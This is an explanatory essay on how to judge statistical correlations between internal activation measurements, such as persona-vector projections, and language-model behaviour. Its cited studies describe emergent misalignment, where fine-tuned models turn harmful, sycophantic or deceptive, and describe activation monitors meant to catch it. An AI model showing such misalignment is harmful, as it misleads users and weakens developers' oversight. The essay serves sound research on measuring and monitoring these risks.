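# Statistical standards for correlations in interpretability and the prediction of AI behavior

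## What is being claimed when an internal measurement is said to predict behavior?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. Many of its findings about large language models are correlations. Researchers take a measurement inside a model, score the model's behavior, and report that the two rise and fall together. Related work correlates behavior in one setting with behavior in another, without measuring anything inside the model. Both kinds of correlation interest developers because testing behavior directly means running a model on many prompts and grading every answer. A measurement that flagged the same problems with less work would be useful. How far a developer can rely on one depends on details that a single correlation coefficient leaves out.

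### From activations to one number

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, typically several thousand, called activations. A list of 4,000 numbers defines a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, so researchers talk about an activation space and directions within it. Most researchers read activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

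In this field, a trait is a behavioral tendency that researchers score across many answers, such as sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right. Researchers usually look for a trait inside a model by provoking both the trait and its opposite and comparing the model's activations. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used this method for four traits in OLMo-3 7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. For each trait, they combined 20 prompts with five phrasings of an instruction to show it, and also had the model write under the opposite instruction. They kept only the answers that were coherent and in character, averaged the activations over those answers at one chosen layer, and subtracted the average for the opposite character from the average for the trait. The result is a trait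 direction, which many authors call a "persona vector".

A projection is a single number for how far an activation lies along a chosen direction. If a is the activation and d the trait direction, then

projection = (a · d) / ‖d‖

where a · d means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and ‖d‖ is the length of d. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built a chatbot-design tool on this formula. The tool projects the activation at the last token of a user's instructions and displays a forecast of the chatbot's personality before the chatbot has answered anything.

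Other researchers track projections during fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialized dataset. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on datasets such as bad medical advice and saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, every ten steps. This training can produce emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned only on harmful medical advice starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. At each checkpoint, the researchers ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the activations, projected the average onto seven trait directions, and subtracted the values from before fine-tuning.

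Few teams can read thousands of answers by hand, so in many correlations the behavior score comes from an LLM judge, a second language model that scores each answer against a written rubric, often from 0 to 100. Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the answers for alignment and excluded code, refusals and incoherent replies. They defined a checkpoint's misalignment rate as the share of remaining answers graded below 30.

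### What r measures

Give each case a point on a scatter plot, with the projection as x and the behavior score as y. Pearson's r is then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages and Σ means a sum over all points. A case that lies above average on both axes, or below average on both, pushes the top of the fraction up, and a case that is high on one and low on the other pulls it down. The bottom rescales the result so that it always falls between −1 and 1. A high r means that the points lie close to a straight line. It does not mean that the line is steep, a distinction that Rusakov (2022), in *A misadventure of the correlation coefficient*, pressed on fellow neuroscientists. A projection can correlate at 0.9 with a behavior that hardly changes.

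Spearman's rank correlation is r computed on the ranks of the values, so it equals 1 if y always rises with x, even along a curve. R² is the share of the variation in y that goes with variation in x. For a straight line with one predictor, R² equals r squared, so an r of 0.7 corresponds to 49%, an example given in *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies* (Miot, 2018). Miot also counts coefficients from 0.71 to 0.9 as strong, but Rusakov points out that such cut-offs are often arbitrary.

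Researchers report p-values and confidence intervals to show how much chance could have affected a result. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation were correct. For a correlation, one of those assumptions is usually that the true correlation is zero. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the true correlation is zero. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value 95% of the time over many valid uses. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and methodology instructors, and reports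 misreadings in every group.

A p-value depends on every assumption used to calculate it. A very small one may mean that a relationship is real, but it may also mean that the researchers picked the result because its p-value was small, or that the observations were not independent, although the formula assumes they are. The p-value alone does not show which explanation is correct.

### What a point stands for

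Rusakov simulated 300 noisy points around a sloping line, sorted them by x into ten bins, and averaged y within each bin. Averaging barely changed the slope but raised r sharply. Given the noise in that simulation, the expected r is roughly 0.2 before averaging and 0.75 after. Behavior scores are also averages, since the score for one checkpoint may pool hundreds of answers. A value of r is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the unit of analysis, which is what each point represents.

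One example of the claim that an internal measurement predicts behavior comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 171 emotion concepts from Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, which ranged from formatting tables to helping someone defraud elderly people, and used the choices to give each activity an Elo score, as in chess ratings. For each emotion, they correlated the activities' Elo scores with the strength of the emotion's direction in the activations while the model read about each activity. Across the 64 activities, all tested on this one model, r was 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile".

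Karny and colleagues validated their tool by comparing the projection with the level of a trait, from 1 to 5, that they had asked another language model to write into a chatbot's instructions. With 25 sets of instructions for each trait, R² ranged from 0.34 for hallucination to 0.90 for the trait with the best fit. This comparison did not measure what the chatbot went on to do, so it supports the claim that the projection tracks what the instructions request but leaves open whether the chatbot follows them. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) does compare the projection with behavior, and reports correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 between the projection from a conversation's first turn and the rate of harmful responses in the second.

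Some studies predict behavior in one setting from behavior in another, so neither variable has to involve activations. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, pushed three models toward each of 24 traits, by fine-tuning, prompting and other means, and measured how far the remaining traits shifted, which they call spillover. Each data point is one pair of traits in one model, such as how much training a model to be cooperative changed its compliance with harmful requests (compliance rose). Spillover from fine-tuning in one model had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with spillover from fine-tuning in the other models. The correlation with spillover from instructing the same model to show the trait was weaker, at 0.58, but instructing a model takes much less compute than fine-tuning. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026)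 similarly compares a trait's rate in the training domain with its rate in unseen domains.

A few models and traits can produce many pairs. One of Hunter and colleagues' comparisons contains 1,909 points, all from three models and 24 traits. Both axes also depend on scores from the same LLM judge, whereas in a plot of projections against behavior the judge normally supplies only the behavior score.

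### Describing, predicting and causing

Claims that a measurement "predicts" behavior vary in strength. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) divides the tasks of data analysis into description, prediction and causal inference, and lists the correlation coefficient among the elementary tools of prediction. But a coefficient calculated from 64 activities only describes those 64 activities. To show that a measurement predicts new cases, researchers have to fix a rule on one set of cases and apply it to another.

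Nghiem and colleagues fitted a monitor for each of four models, using 624 checkpoints from 48 training runs in total. They then tested the monitors on 468 checkpoints from 36 further runs, which used the same models but three new datasets. The monitors missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. This is prediction in a full sense, but it is not forecasting, because in the 24 runs that turned dangerous, the alarm came before the behavior crossed the threshold in only four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. Nghiem and colleagues also write that the monitor detects the onset of misalignment "without identifying its causal mechanism", so it does not explain the behavior either.

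Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to illustrate the difference between predicting a behavior and causing it. If a pattern of activations at some layer predicts whether a model will refuse a request, one may conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer. But an earlier layer might encode some other concept that drives both the pattern and the refusal, in which case changing the pattern could leave the refusal unchanged. To test whether the pattern causes refusal, researchers have to intervene, commonly by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs.

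Sofroniew and colleagues ran this test after measuring their correlations. They steered the model on half of the activities and left the other half unsteered. Steering with the "blissful" direction raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the size of the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with the correlation they had measured beforehand. Each data point in this comparison is an emotion, whereas in the earlier correlations it was an activity. These results are good evidence that the directions causally affect one model's stated preferences. They do not identify the mechanism, because by Joshi and colleagues' standard an intervention supports conclusions only about the conditions tested.

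A direction can also have a causal effect on a behavior that the model it came from seldom shows. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that directions from early OLMo-3 checkpoints, which seldom expressed a trait on request, could steer as strongly as directions from later checkpoints. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the more general point that accurate prediction does not identify a causal effect, and that even when a causal effect is established, useful predictions about individuals are not guaranteed.

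Which of these claims a developer needs to establish depends on the use. Hernán and colleagues observe that a previous hospital stay may predict death among patients with heart failure, though nobody would keep patients out of hospital to save them. Such a predictor can be used to raise an alarm if the relationship holds for new patients, but it can't be the basis for a treatment. Similarly, a team can decide when to inspect a checkpoint without a causal explanation, but it needs one if it plans to suppress a trait by editing activations.

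### An invented study

The following study is an invention. Nobody ran it, and its numbers serve only to make the arithmetic concrete.

A team fine-tunes two models on each of eight datasets separately and saves five checkpoints per run, which makes 16 runs and 80 checkpoints. Before fine-tuning, it extracts a direction from each model for each of three traits, which are sycophancy, unsafe advice and made-up facts. At every checkpoint, the team averages the activations over a fixed set of neutral prompts and projects the average onto each direction. A single LLM judge then scores the checkpoint's answers to a separate set of questions from 0 to 100 for each trait. Each data point pairs a checkpoint's projection with its average judge score for one trait, giving 80 points per trait and 240 in all. The team computes the correlation, r, at each of the models' 32 layers and reports the best layer,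 where r is 0.90.

The correlation of 0.90 across 240 points gives an R² of 0.81 and a p-value below 10⁻⁸⁰ against a true correlation of zero. The textbook 95% interval, which depends only on r and the number of points, runs from about 0.87 to 0.92. To compute it, one converts r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal, where 0.90 becomes 1.47, then adds and subtracts 1.96/√(240 − 3), which is about 0.13, and converts back. This interval is naive because it treats the points as separate pieces of evidence and ignores how the team arrived at them.

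Nghiem and colleagues used a design like the invented team's. They combined four models, four datasets and three seeds, with 13 checkpoints per run, to get 624 calibration checkpoints. A seed is the random starting value of a training run, so a new seed gives a repeat of the same experiment. Unlike the invented team, they also ran a separate test on new datasets.

Would r stay near 0.90 with eight other datasets or three other traits? Does the correlation hold within each model and each trait, or does it come mostly from differences between these groups? How much evidence does a fifth checkpoint add to the first four, and how much does a second base model add if it shares an ancestor with the first? How do the judge's random errors affect r, and how would r change if the judge also favored something unrelated to the trait, such as long answers? If none of the 32 layers carried any signal,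 how high would the best layer's correlation be by chance? Would a much simpler predictor, such as the number of training steps, do as well? How high would r be for a trait, a dataset and a model that were not used in the study?

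## How much can a correlation across a handful of models, datasets or traits show?

The invented team got its narrow interval, 0.87 to 0.92, by entering 240 points into a formula, although it had only eight datasets. If it averaged its measurements so that each dataset became one point, and r was again 0.90, the same formula with n = 8 would give an interval from 0.53 to 0.98. The true correlation could be nearly perfect, or low enough that the predictor accounts for only about 28% of the variation in behavior.

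### Fisher's interval

If two variables are normally distributed and linearly related, their sample correlation r varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about (1 − ρ²)/√n, where ρ is the true correlation and n is the number of data points. With eight points, the standard deviation is 0.35 when ρ is 0 but only 0.07 when ρ is 0.9, so the same margin of error can't be used for every r. The distribution of r is also lopsided when ρ is near 1, because r can't exceed 1.

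Fisher's solution was to stretch the scale until the spread no longer depended on ρ. If f is the stretched scale, a small change in r changes f by f′ times as much, so the spread of f is about f′(ρ) × (1 − ρ²)/√n. This is constant if f′(ρ) = 1/(1 − ρ²), and integrating gives

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

The standard error of z is then roughly 1/√n, though 1/√(n − 3) is more accurate in small samples. For r = 0.90 and n = 8, z is 1.47 and its standard error is 1/√5, or 0.45. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives limits of 0.60 and 2.35 for z. Converting these back with r = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1) gives limits of 0.53 and 0.98 for the correlation.

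| n | 95% interval if r = 0.50 | if r = 0.70 | if r = 0.90 | Smallest r with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.68 to 0.96 | −0.48 to 0.98 | 0.09 to 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 8 | −0.32 to 0.89 | −0.01 to 0.94 | 0.53 to 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 13 | −0.07 to 0.82 | 0.24 to 0.90 | 0.69 to 0.97 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 | 0.37 to 0.87 | 0.76 to 0.96 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.17 to 0.73 | 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.36 |
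| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.20 |

At n = 3 the formula divides by zero and gives no interval at all.

These intervals are about as wide as they should be. In *Underestimation of Pearson's product moment correlation statistic*, Humphreys, Puth and colleagues (2018) drew 1,000 samples of ten points from normal populations at each of six true correlations, and Fisher's 95% interval contained the true value between 94.8% and 96.4% of the time. They found that r slightly underestimates ρ on average, but by less than 5% once n exceeds 15, and concluded that imprecision is usually the bigger problem.

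The last column of the table shows why small studies so often report large correlations. With eight points, r has to reach about 0.71 before p falls below 0.05, so if researchers publish only significant results, every published r from eight points will be at least that high, whatever the true correlation is. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) reports simulations of two unrelated variables in which the false positives had correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.75 with 15 points and 0.2 to 0.25 with 100 points. Because false positives from small samples are always large, the size of a correlation in a small sample doesn't show that the effect is real, though readers tend to assume it does.

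### Outliers, clusters and the bootstrap

Fisher's interval can be badly wrong if the data depart from its assumptions. Skewed data are common in this field. For example, most checkpoints may score near zero for harm while a few score very high. A single outlier can cause a larger error. If seven points have no correlation and a standard deviation of 1 on each axis, adding an eighth point four standard deviations above their mean on both axes raises the correlation to 0.70. Makin and Orban de Xivry produced the same effect by moving one of 20 points away from the rest, and again by splitting 20 uncorrelated points into two groups of ten and moving the groups apart. In both cases r rose steadily with the distance.

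The usual alternative is the bootstrap. A program draws n points at random, with replacement, from the n observed ones and computes r. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *Better Ways to Improve Standards in Brain-Behavior Correlation Analysis* recommends comparing this interval with the one from the formula. In one example with outliers, r was 0.49 with n = 17. The formula's interval, 0.01 to 0.79, narrowly excluded zero, but the bootstrap interval, −0.19 to 0.87, included it. In a second, better-behaved dataset, the two intervals were nearly the same.

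The bootstrap can only resample the points that a study has. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) shows that the bootstrap understates the standard error of a mean by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), which is about 6% at n = 8 and 18% at n = 3. In simulations by Humphreys and colleagues, a refined bootstrap interval for ten points contained a true correlation of 0.9 only 92.0% of the time, against 94.9% for Fisher's interval. The bootstrap fails with three points because 18 of the 27 equally likely resamples contain exactly two different points, and the correlation between two points is always 1 or −1.

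The width of a bootstrap interval also depends on what is resampled. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured how far eight kinds of bad behavior increased. Their bootstrap interval for the average increase in one model, Gemma-3-12B, runs from 0.213 to 0.225. It is so narrow because they resampled only the 3,202 test questions. They trained each model once per dataset, and they warn that the interval leaves out the variation between training runs. It also doesn't show how another model would behave.

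### Three traits are a sample of three

A team that finds that its projection correlates with sycophancy, unsafe advice and made-up facts has tested three traits, no matter how many answers it scored. Scoring ten thousand answers can give a precise estimate of the correlation for sycophancy in the models tested, but it does little to show whether the projection would also correlate with a fourth trait.

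If the projection had no real connection with behavior, and each trait was as likely to give a negative correlation as a positive one, all three correlations would be positive one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½). All three would have the same sign, positive or negative, one time in four. With the direction fixed in advance, five traits would have to agree for the chance to fall below 5%, to 1 in 32.

The sizes of the correlations carry more information than their signs, but often less than one would hope. Suppose the three traits give r = 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60. On Fisher's scale these are 1.83, 1.26 and 0.69, with an average of 1.26 and a standard error of 0.33. With three values, a 95% interval needs a multiplier of 4.30 instead of 1.96, so it runs from −0.15 to 2.67. Converted back, the interval for the average correlation across traits of this kind is −0.15 to 0.99, even though all three correlations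 looked strong.

Real traits can differ at least this much. Domingues and colleagues compared their eight behaviors with the score that most studies of emergent misalignment use, the share of answers to eight standard questions that a judge rates as misaligned. Across 104 fine-tuned models, R² between this score and the change in a behavior was 0.79 for anti-human sentiment, 0.77 for hallucination and 0.76 for abusive content, but 0.43 for sycophancy and 0.28 for deception. A team that tested only the first three behaviors would have thought the score much more dependable than a team that tested only sycophancy and deception.

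### Extreme datasets raise r

The choice of datasets affects r in a more predictable way. Suppose behavior follows a straight line in the projection, plus noise of constant size. R² is the variance that comes from the line divided by that variance plus the noise. Choosing datasets that are further apart increases the first part and leaves the noise alone. If the standard deviation of the projection grows by a factor u, the new correlation is

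r′ = ur / √(1 + (u² − 1)r²)

A correlation of 0.4 becomes 0.79 when the spread triples, even though the predictor and the model stay the same. An r of 0.90 from a very wide range of datasets falls to 0.57 on datasets with a third of the spread. These figures come from a formula that corrects for range restriction. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) traces it to the psychologist Thorndike. Admissions researchers use it because they see grades only for admitted applicants, whose test scores cover a narrow range. The formula assumes a linear relationship and equal scatter along the line.

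A team that fine-tunes on four datasets full of dangerous advice and four harmless ones is sampling extremes, which can be a sensible way to find out whether a relationship exists. In *How to Enhance the Power to Detect Brain–Behavior Correlations With Limited Resources*, de Haas (2018) simulated researchers who give 180 people a cheap behavioral test and scan only the 15 highest and 15 lowest scorers. These 30 scans detected a true correlation of 0.3 more than 85% of the time, which would take about 100 scans without the selection. When the true correlation was zero, the false positive rate stayed at 5%. However, selecting extremes this way widens the spread of scores by a factor of about 1.9, so by the formula above, a population correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.5.

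The inflated value is misleading when someone reads it as the accuracy to expect on ordinary data. A developer checking a new fine-tuning dataset mostly needs to tell a slightly risky one from a harmless one, and an r computed from extreme groups overstates how well the predictor can do that. The slope and the typical prediction error, in points on the behavior scale, are better guides because, under the same assumptions, they do not depend on the spread. De Haas also warns that extreme groups can hide a curve, since a straight line, a step and a late upturn all fit two clusters of points at the ends about equally well.

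### Does emergent misalignment grow with model size?

All of these problems appear in the evidence on whether larger models are more prone to emergent misalignment, in which harmful behavior learned through narrow fine-tuning spreads to unrelated subjects. Domingues and colleagues' definition also requires that the change in behavior not merely reflect a loss of capability.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned two copies each of GPT-4o and 12 open models, one on code with security flaws and the other on secure code. Each copy then completed 240 sentences, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", three times each, and an LLM judge scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. A model's delta is its average score after training on secure code minus its average score after training on insecure code. A positive delta means that training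 on insecure code left the model less aligned than training on secure code did.

Across the 13 models, the paper reports a correlation of 0.67 between size and delta (p = 0.012) and states that size "strongly predicts" severity. The 95% confidence interval from Fisher's transformation runs from 0.19 to 0.89, so size could explain anywhere from about 4% to 80% of the variance, compared with the reported 45%. Even this interval assumes that the 13 models are independent, though they come from only a few families.

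They also publish the deltas for each open model and seed, which makes it possible to see where the correlation comes from.

| Model | Size (billion parameters) | Delta, first seed | Delta, second seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 | 3.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29 | 1.82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o | about 200 (estimate) | – | – | 2.38 |
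| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06 | 1.53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 | −0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0.07 | – | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

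Because the model sizes are so uneven, the correlation may depend on the scale used to measure them. The two DeepSeek models account for 78% of the squared deviation in size among the 12 open models in raw parameter counts, but 43% on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same. Recomputing r from the averages on both scales gives the following.

| Models included | n | r, raw size | r, log size | 95% interval, log size |
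|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.35 to 0.92 |
| Open models | 12 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.29 to 0.92 |
| Open models except the two at 671 billion | 10 | 0.51 | 0.49 | −0.20 to 0.85 |
| Models below 200 billion | 9 | 0.32 | 0.34 | −0.42 to 0.82 |
| Models up to 30 billion | 6 | 0.22 | 0.10 | −0.77 to 0.84 |

Schreiber and Goldstein do not state which scale they used, and neither scale reproduces their r of 0.67 from the published deltas. The choice of scale cannot explain why they report a Spearman correlation of 0.65 when the table gives 0.76, because taking logarithms leaves ranks unchanged. The recomputed values are higher than the published ones, so the discrepancy does not weaken their case.

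Without the two largest models, r falls from 0.74 to 0.49 and the interval includes zero, so the remaining ten models could not have established the relationship by themselves. Part of this drop is expected, because removing the two models also shrinks the spread of log size to 77% of what it was, and by the range formula this alone would lower r to about 0.65. The drop therefore doesn't show that those two models created the correlation. They also belong in the data, since models of 671 billion parameters are real systems that people fine-tune, and Makin and Orban de Xivry caution against discarding extreme points that may be genuine observations.

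The models seem to form two groups rather than a line. The four models with 200 billion parameters or more have an average delta of 2.26, and the other nine average 0.22, with only Llama-3.1-70B overlapping the larger group. If size made no difference, four models picked at random from the 13 would rank this high only about 3 times in 1,000. That is fairly strong evidence about these 13 models, but the 200 billion cutoff was chosen after seeing the results, and two of the four are versions of the same DeepSeek model. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge most of this in their limitations section, writing that a few large models or differences between families could drive the correlation and that the relationship "may not be continuous". Unlike a steady trend, a threshold around 200 billion would give a developer choosing between 8 and 70 billion parameters no reason to prefer the smaller model.

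Their second experiment, with fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, found a higher correlation between size and delta: 0.90 across 12 models, with an interval from 0.67 to 0.97. This is good evidence that the pattern does not depend on insecure code, but weaker evidence about other models, because the 12 are the same open models as before. Without individual deltas for this experiment, readers can't check how much of the 0.90 depends on the two DeepSeek models.

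According to Schreiber and Goldstein, an earlier study by Dickson found the opposite sign. Among models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones were less misaligned (r = −0.63, p = 0.07). Those values correspond to nine models and a 95% confidence interval from −0.91 to 0.06. Schreiber and Goldstein argue that the two results are compatible if the effect begins only above 200 billion parameters. Their own six smallest models, with r = 0.10, are too few to confirm or contradict a negative trend in that range.

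Domingues and colleagues report "no clear relationship" with size in their eight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. The correlation between the models' averages and log size is r = −0.15, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.62. This counts against a strong steady trend among small and medium models, but the models are too small to test a threshold at 200 billion parameters.

Comparing model sizes within one family removes some of the differences between developers. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) does this with six Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, each trained repeatedly on its own outputs. The increase in misalignment on harmful prompts grew with every step up in size. Six models would fall into that order by chance once in 720 times, so these six points are real evidence of a trend. However, the trend comes from one family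 under a different kind of training, and the smaller models complied with more harmful requests to begin with, which left them less room to get worse.

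## Does the correlation hold within groups or only between them?

The invented team's 240 points can be grouped by trait (80 points each), dataset (30 each) or model (120 each). An r of 0.90 across all 240 could mean that the projection tracks behavior from checkpoint to checkpoint within each group. It could also mean only that groups with high average projections have high average scores.

### Splitting the covariance

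The top of the fraction in Pearson's r, divided by the number of points N, is the covariance of x and y. Suppose group g has n_g points and averages x̄_g and ȳ_g. Each point's distance from the overall average is its distance from its group's average plus the group's distance from the overall average. Multiplying this out gives

(1/N) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) = Σ (n_g/N)(x̄_g − x̄)(ȳ_g − ȳ) + (1/N) Σ(xᵢ − x̄_g)(yᵢ − ȳ_g)

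The cross terms vanish because deviations from a group's average sum to zero. The first term on the right is the between-group covariance and the second is the within-group covariance.

In the following invented example, a team measures four checkpoints on each of three datasets.

| Dataset | Average projection | Average judge score | Checkpoints (projection, score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 2 | 10 | (1, 0), (1, 20), (3, 0), (3, 20) |
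| Borderline | 5 | 40 | (4, 30), (4, 50), (6, 30), (6, 50) |
| Dangerous | 8 | 70 | (7, 60), (7, 80), (9, 60), (9, 80) |

Within every dataset, r is exactly zero because high projections go with high scores as often as with low ones. The pooled covariance of 60 therefore comes entirely from differences between datasets. With variances of 7 and 700, the pooled r is 60/√(7 × 700), or 0.86, and the textbook p-value is about 0.0004. The projection would rank these datasets correctly, but it would be useless for choosing among checkpoints trained on the same dataset.

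If s_x and s_y are the shares of the variance in x and y that lie between groups, then

r = r_between × √(s_x × s_y) + r_within × √((1 − s_x)(1 − s_y))

In the example, 6/7 of the variance on each axis lies between groups, so the pooled r is 1 × 0.86 + 0 = 0.86. When most of the variance on both axes lies between groups, the within-group correlation hardly affects the pooled r.

### Group averages and Simpson's paradox

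Sociologists in the first half of the twentieth century often had figures only for whole areas and used them to draw conclusions about individuals. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), Robinson used the 1930 United States census to show how wrong such conclusions could be. The percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents had a correlation of 0.946 across nine regions and 0.773 across the 48 states, but the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 across individuals. For foreign birth and illiteracy, the correlation changed sign, from −0.619 across regions to 0.118 across individuals, because immigrants were more often illiterate than other residents but tended to live in regions where illiteracy was low.

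Simpson's paradox occurs when splitting a population into groups changes the type of a relationship, for example from negative to positive. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) also describes two related paradoxes. In Yule's association paradox, a relationship exists in the whole population but in none of the groups, as with the three datasets above. In the amalgamation paradox, the relationship is stronger or weaker in the whole population than in every group.

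*Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tested whether the similarity between a model's representations of two languages predicts how well name recognition transfers between them. Higher similarity predicted better transfer within each of three models, but the correlation was negative when the models were pooled. One model, AfriBERTa, had the highest average similarity and the lowest average accuracy, and this difference between models outweighed the trend within them.

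Pooling can also lead researchers to pick the wrong predictor. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) compared two internal measurements, angular dispersion and effective rank, on a reasoning task in African languages. Angular dispersion looked useful and effective rank looked useless, but controlling for language reversed this. *What Do Digital Traces Predict?* (2026), which studied students rather than AI, found that the content of the web pages students consulted correlated with one of their scores, but the correlation almost disappeared within tasks.

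| Source | Predictor | Groups | Pooled | Within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* | Match between languages | Models | −0.18 | 0.37, 0.51 and 0.60 |
| *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* | Angular dispersion | Languages | 0.296 | 0.061 |
| *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* | Effective rank | Languages | −0.009 | −0.127 |
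| *What Do Digital Traces Predict?* | Content of web pages | Tasks | 0.415 | 0.015 |

### Averaging over many answers

Robinson's correlations grew with the size of the areas for the same reason that r rose when Rusakov averaged points within bins. Averaging judge scores over a checkpoint's answers has this effect too, and a formula gives its size. Let r₁ be the correlation between a checkpoint's projection and the score of a single answer, and let s be the share of the variance in single-answer scores that lies between checkpoints. Averaging k answers per checkpoint leaves the differences between checkpoints alone and divides the remaining variance by k, provided that the answers vary independently. The correlation becomes

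r_k = r₁ / √(s + (1 − s)/k)

If r₁ is 0.2 and s is 0.05, averaging ten answers raises the correlation to 0.53 and averaging 100 raises it to 0.82. The projection still explains only 4% of the variance in single answers.

Psychologists use closely related arithmetic, the Spearman–Brown formula, to calculate how much more reliable extra items make a questionnaire. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026), which studies questionnaires given to language models, a single item has a reliability of 0.53, so about half the variance in its scores reflects real differences. Averaging 12 items raises the reliability to about 0.93.

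Both 0.2 and 0.82 are correct. A developer deciding which checkpoint to release cares about average behavior over many answers, so 0.82 is the relevant value. A filter that has to stop individual harmful answers needs to distinguish between answers from the same checkpoint. A projection that is the same for all of those answers can't do that, however strongly it correlates with the checkpoint averages.

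*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured how this difference affects choosing the best answer to a prompt. GPT-5 judged four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 across all answers, but at 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. About 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores lay between prompts. By the formula for pooled r, agreement within prompts contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47. When GPT-5 picked the best of four answers, it achieved 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

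The judge often gave several answers the same score, which was part of the problem. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the figure from 21% to 61%. Landesberg adds that the overall correlation can still be appropriate for comparing models across many prompts.

By the same reasoning, *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) correlates an internal measurement with accuracy separately within each language, because a user wants to know which topics a model will get wrong in a given language. Pooling the languages gave a much weaker correlation because some languages are harder for the model overall.

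### Roles on the Assistant Axis

Grouping and averaging both affect how to read the correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 in *The Assistant Axis*. The axis is a direction in activation space that runs from a model's average activation while playing various characters to its average activation as the default assistant. To get a wide range of projections onto the axis, the researchers paired each of 275 role prompts with each of 10 unrelated questions, which produced 2,750 opening turns. They followed each opening turn with 440 different harmful requests, one at a time, and had an LLM judge label the answers. Each data point is one opening turn with its rate of harmful answers.

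Each rate is based on 440 answers, so its standard error from sampling is at most about 2.4 percentage points. The projection accounts for 15% to 27% of the variance in these rates, so much of the remaining variance probably reflects real differences between opening turns. In the paper's example, "angel" and "demon" lie at a similar distance from the assistant, but the demon role leads to more harmful answers. The axis measures how far the model has moved from its usual character, but not what kind of character it has moved toward.

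This makes the projection more useful at the assistant end than one would expect from r. Opening turns close to that end very rarely led to harmful answers, while those far from it led to anything from harmless to harmful behavior. A developer could use a high projection as a sign that a conversation is probably safe, but a low one would mostly be a reason to look more closely.

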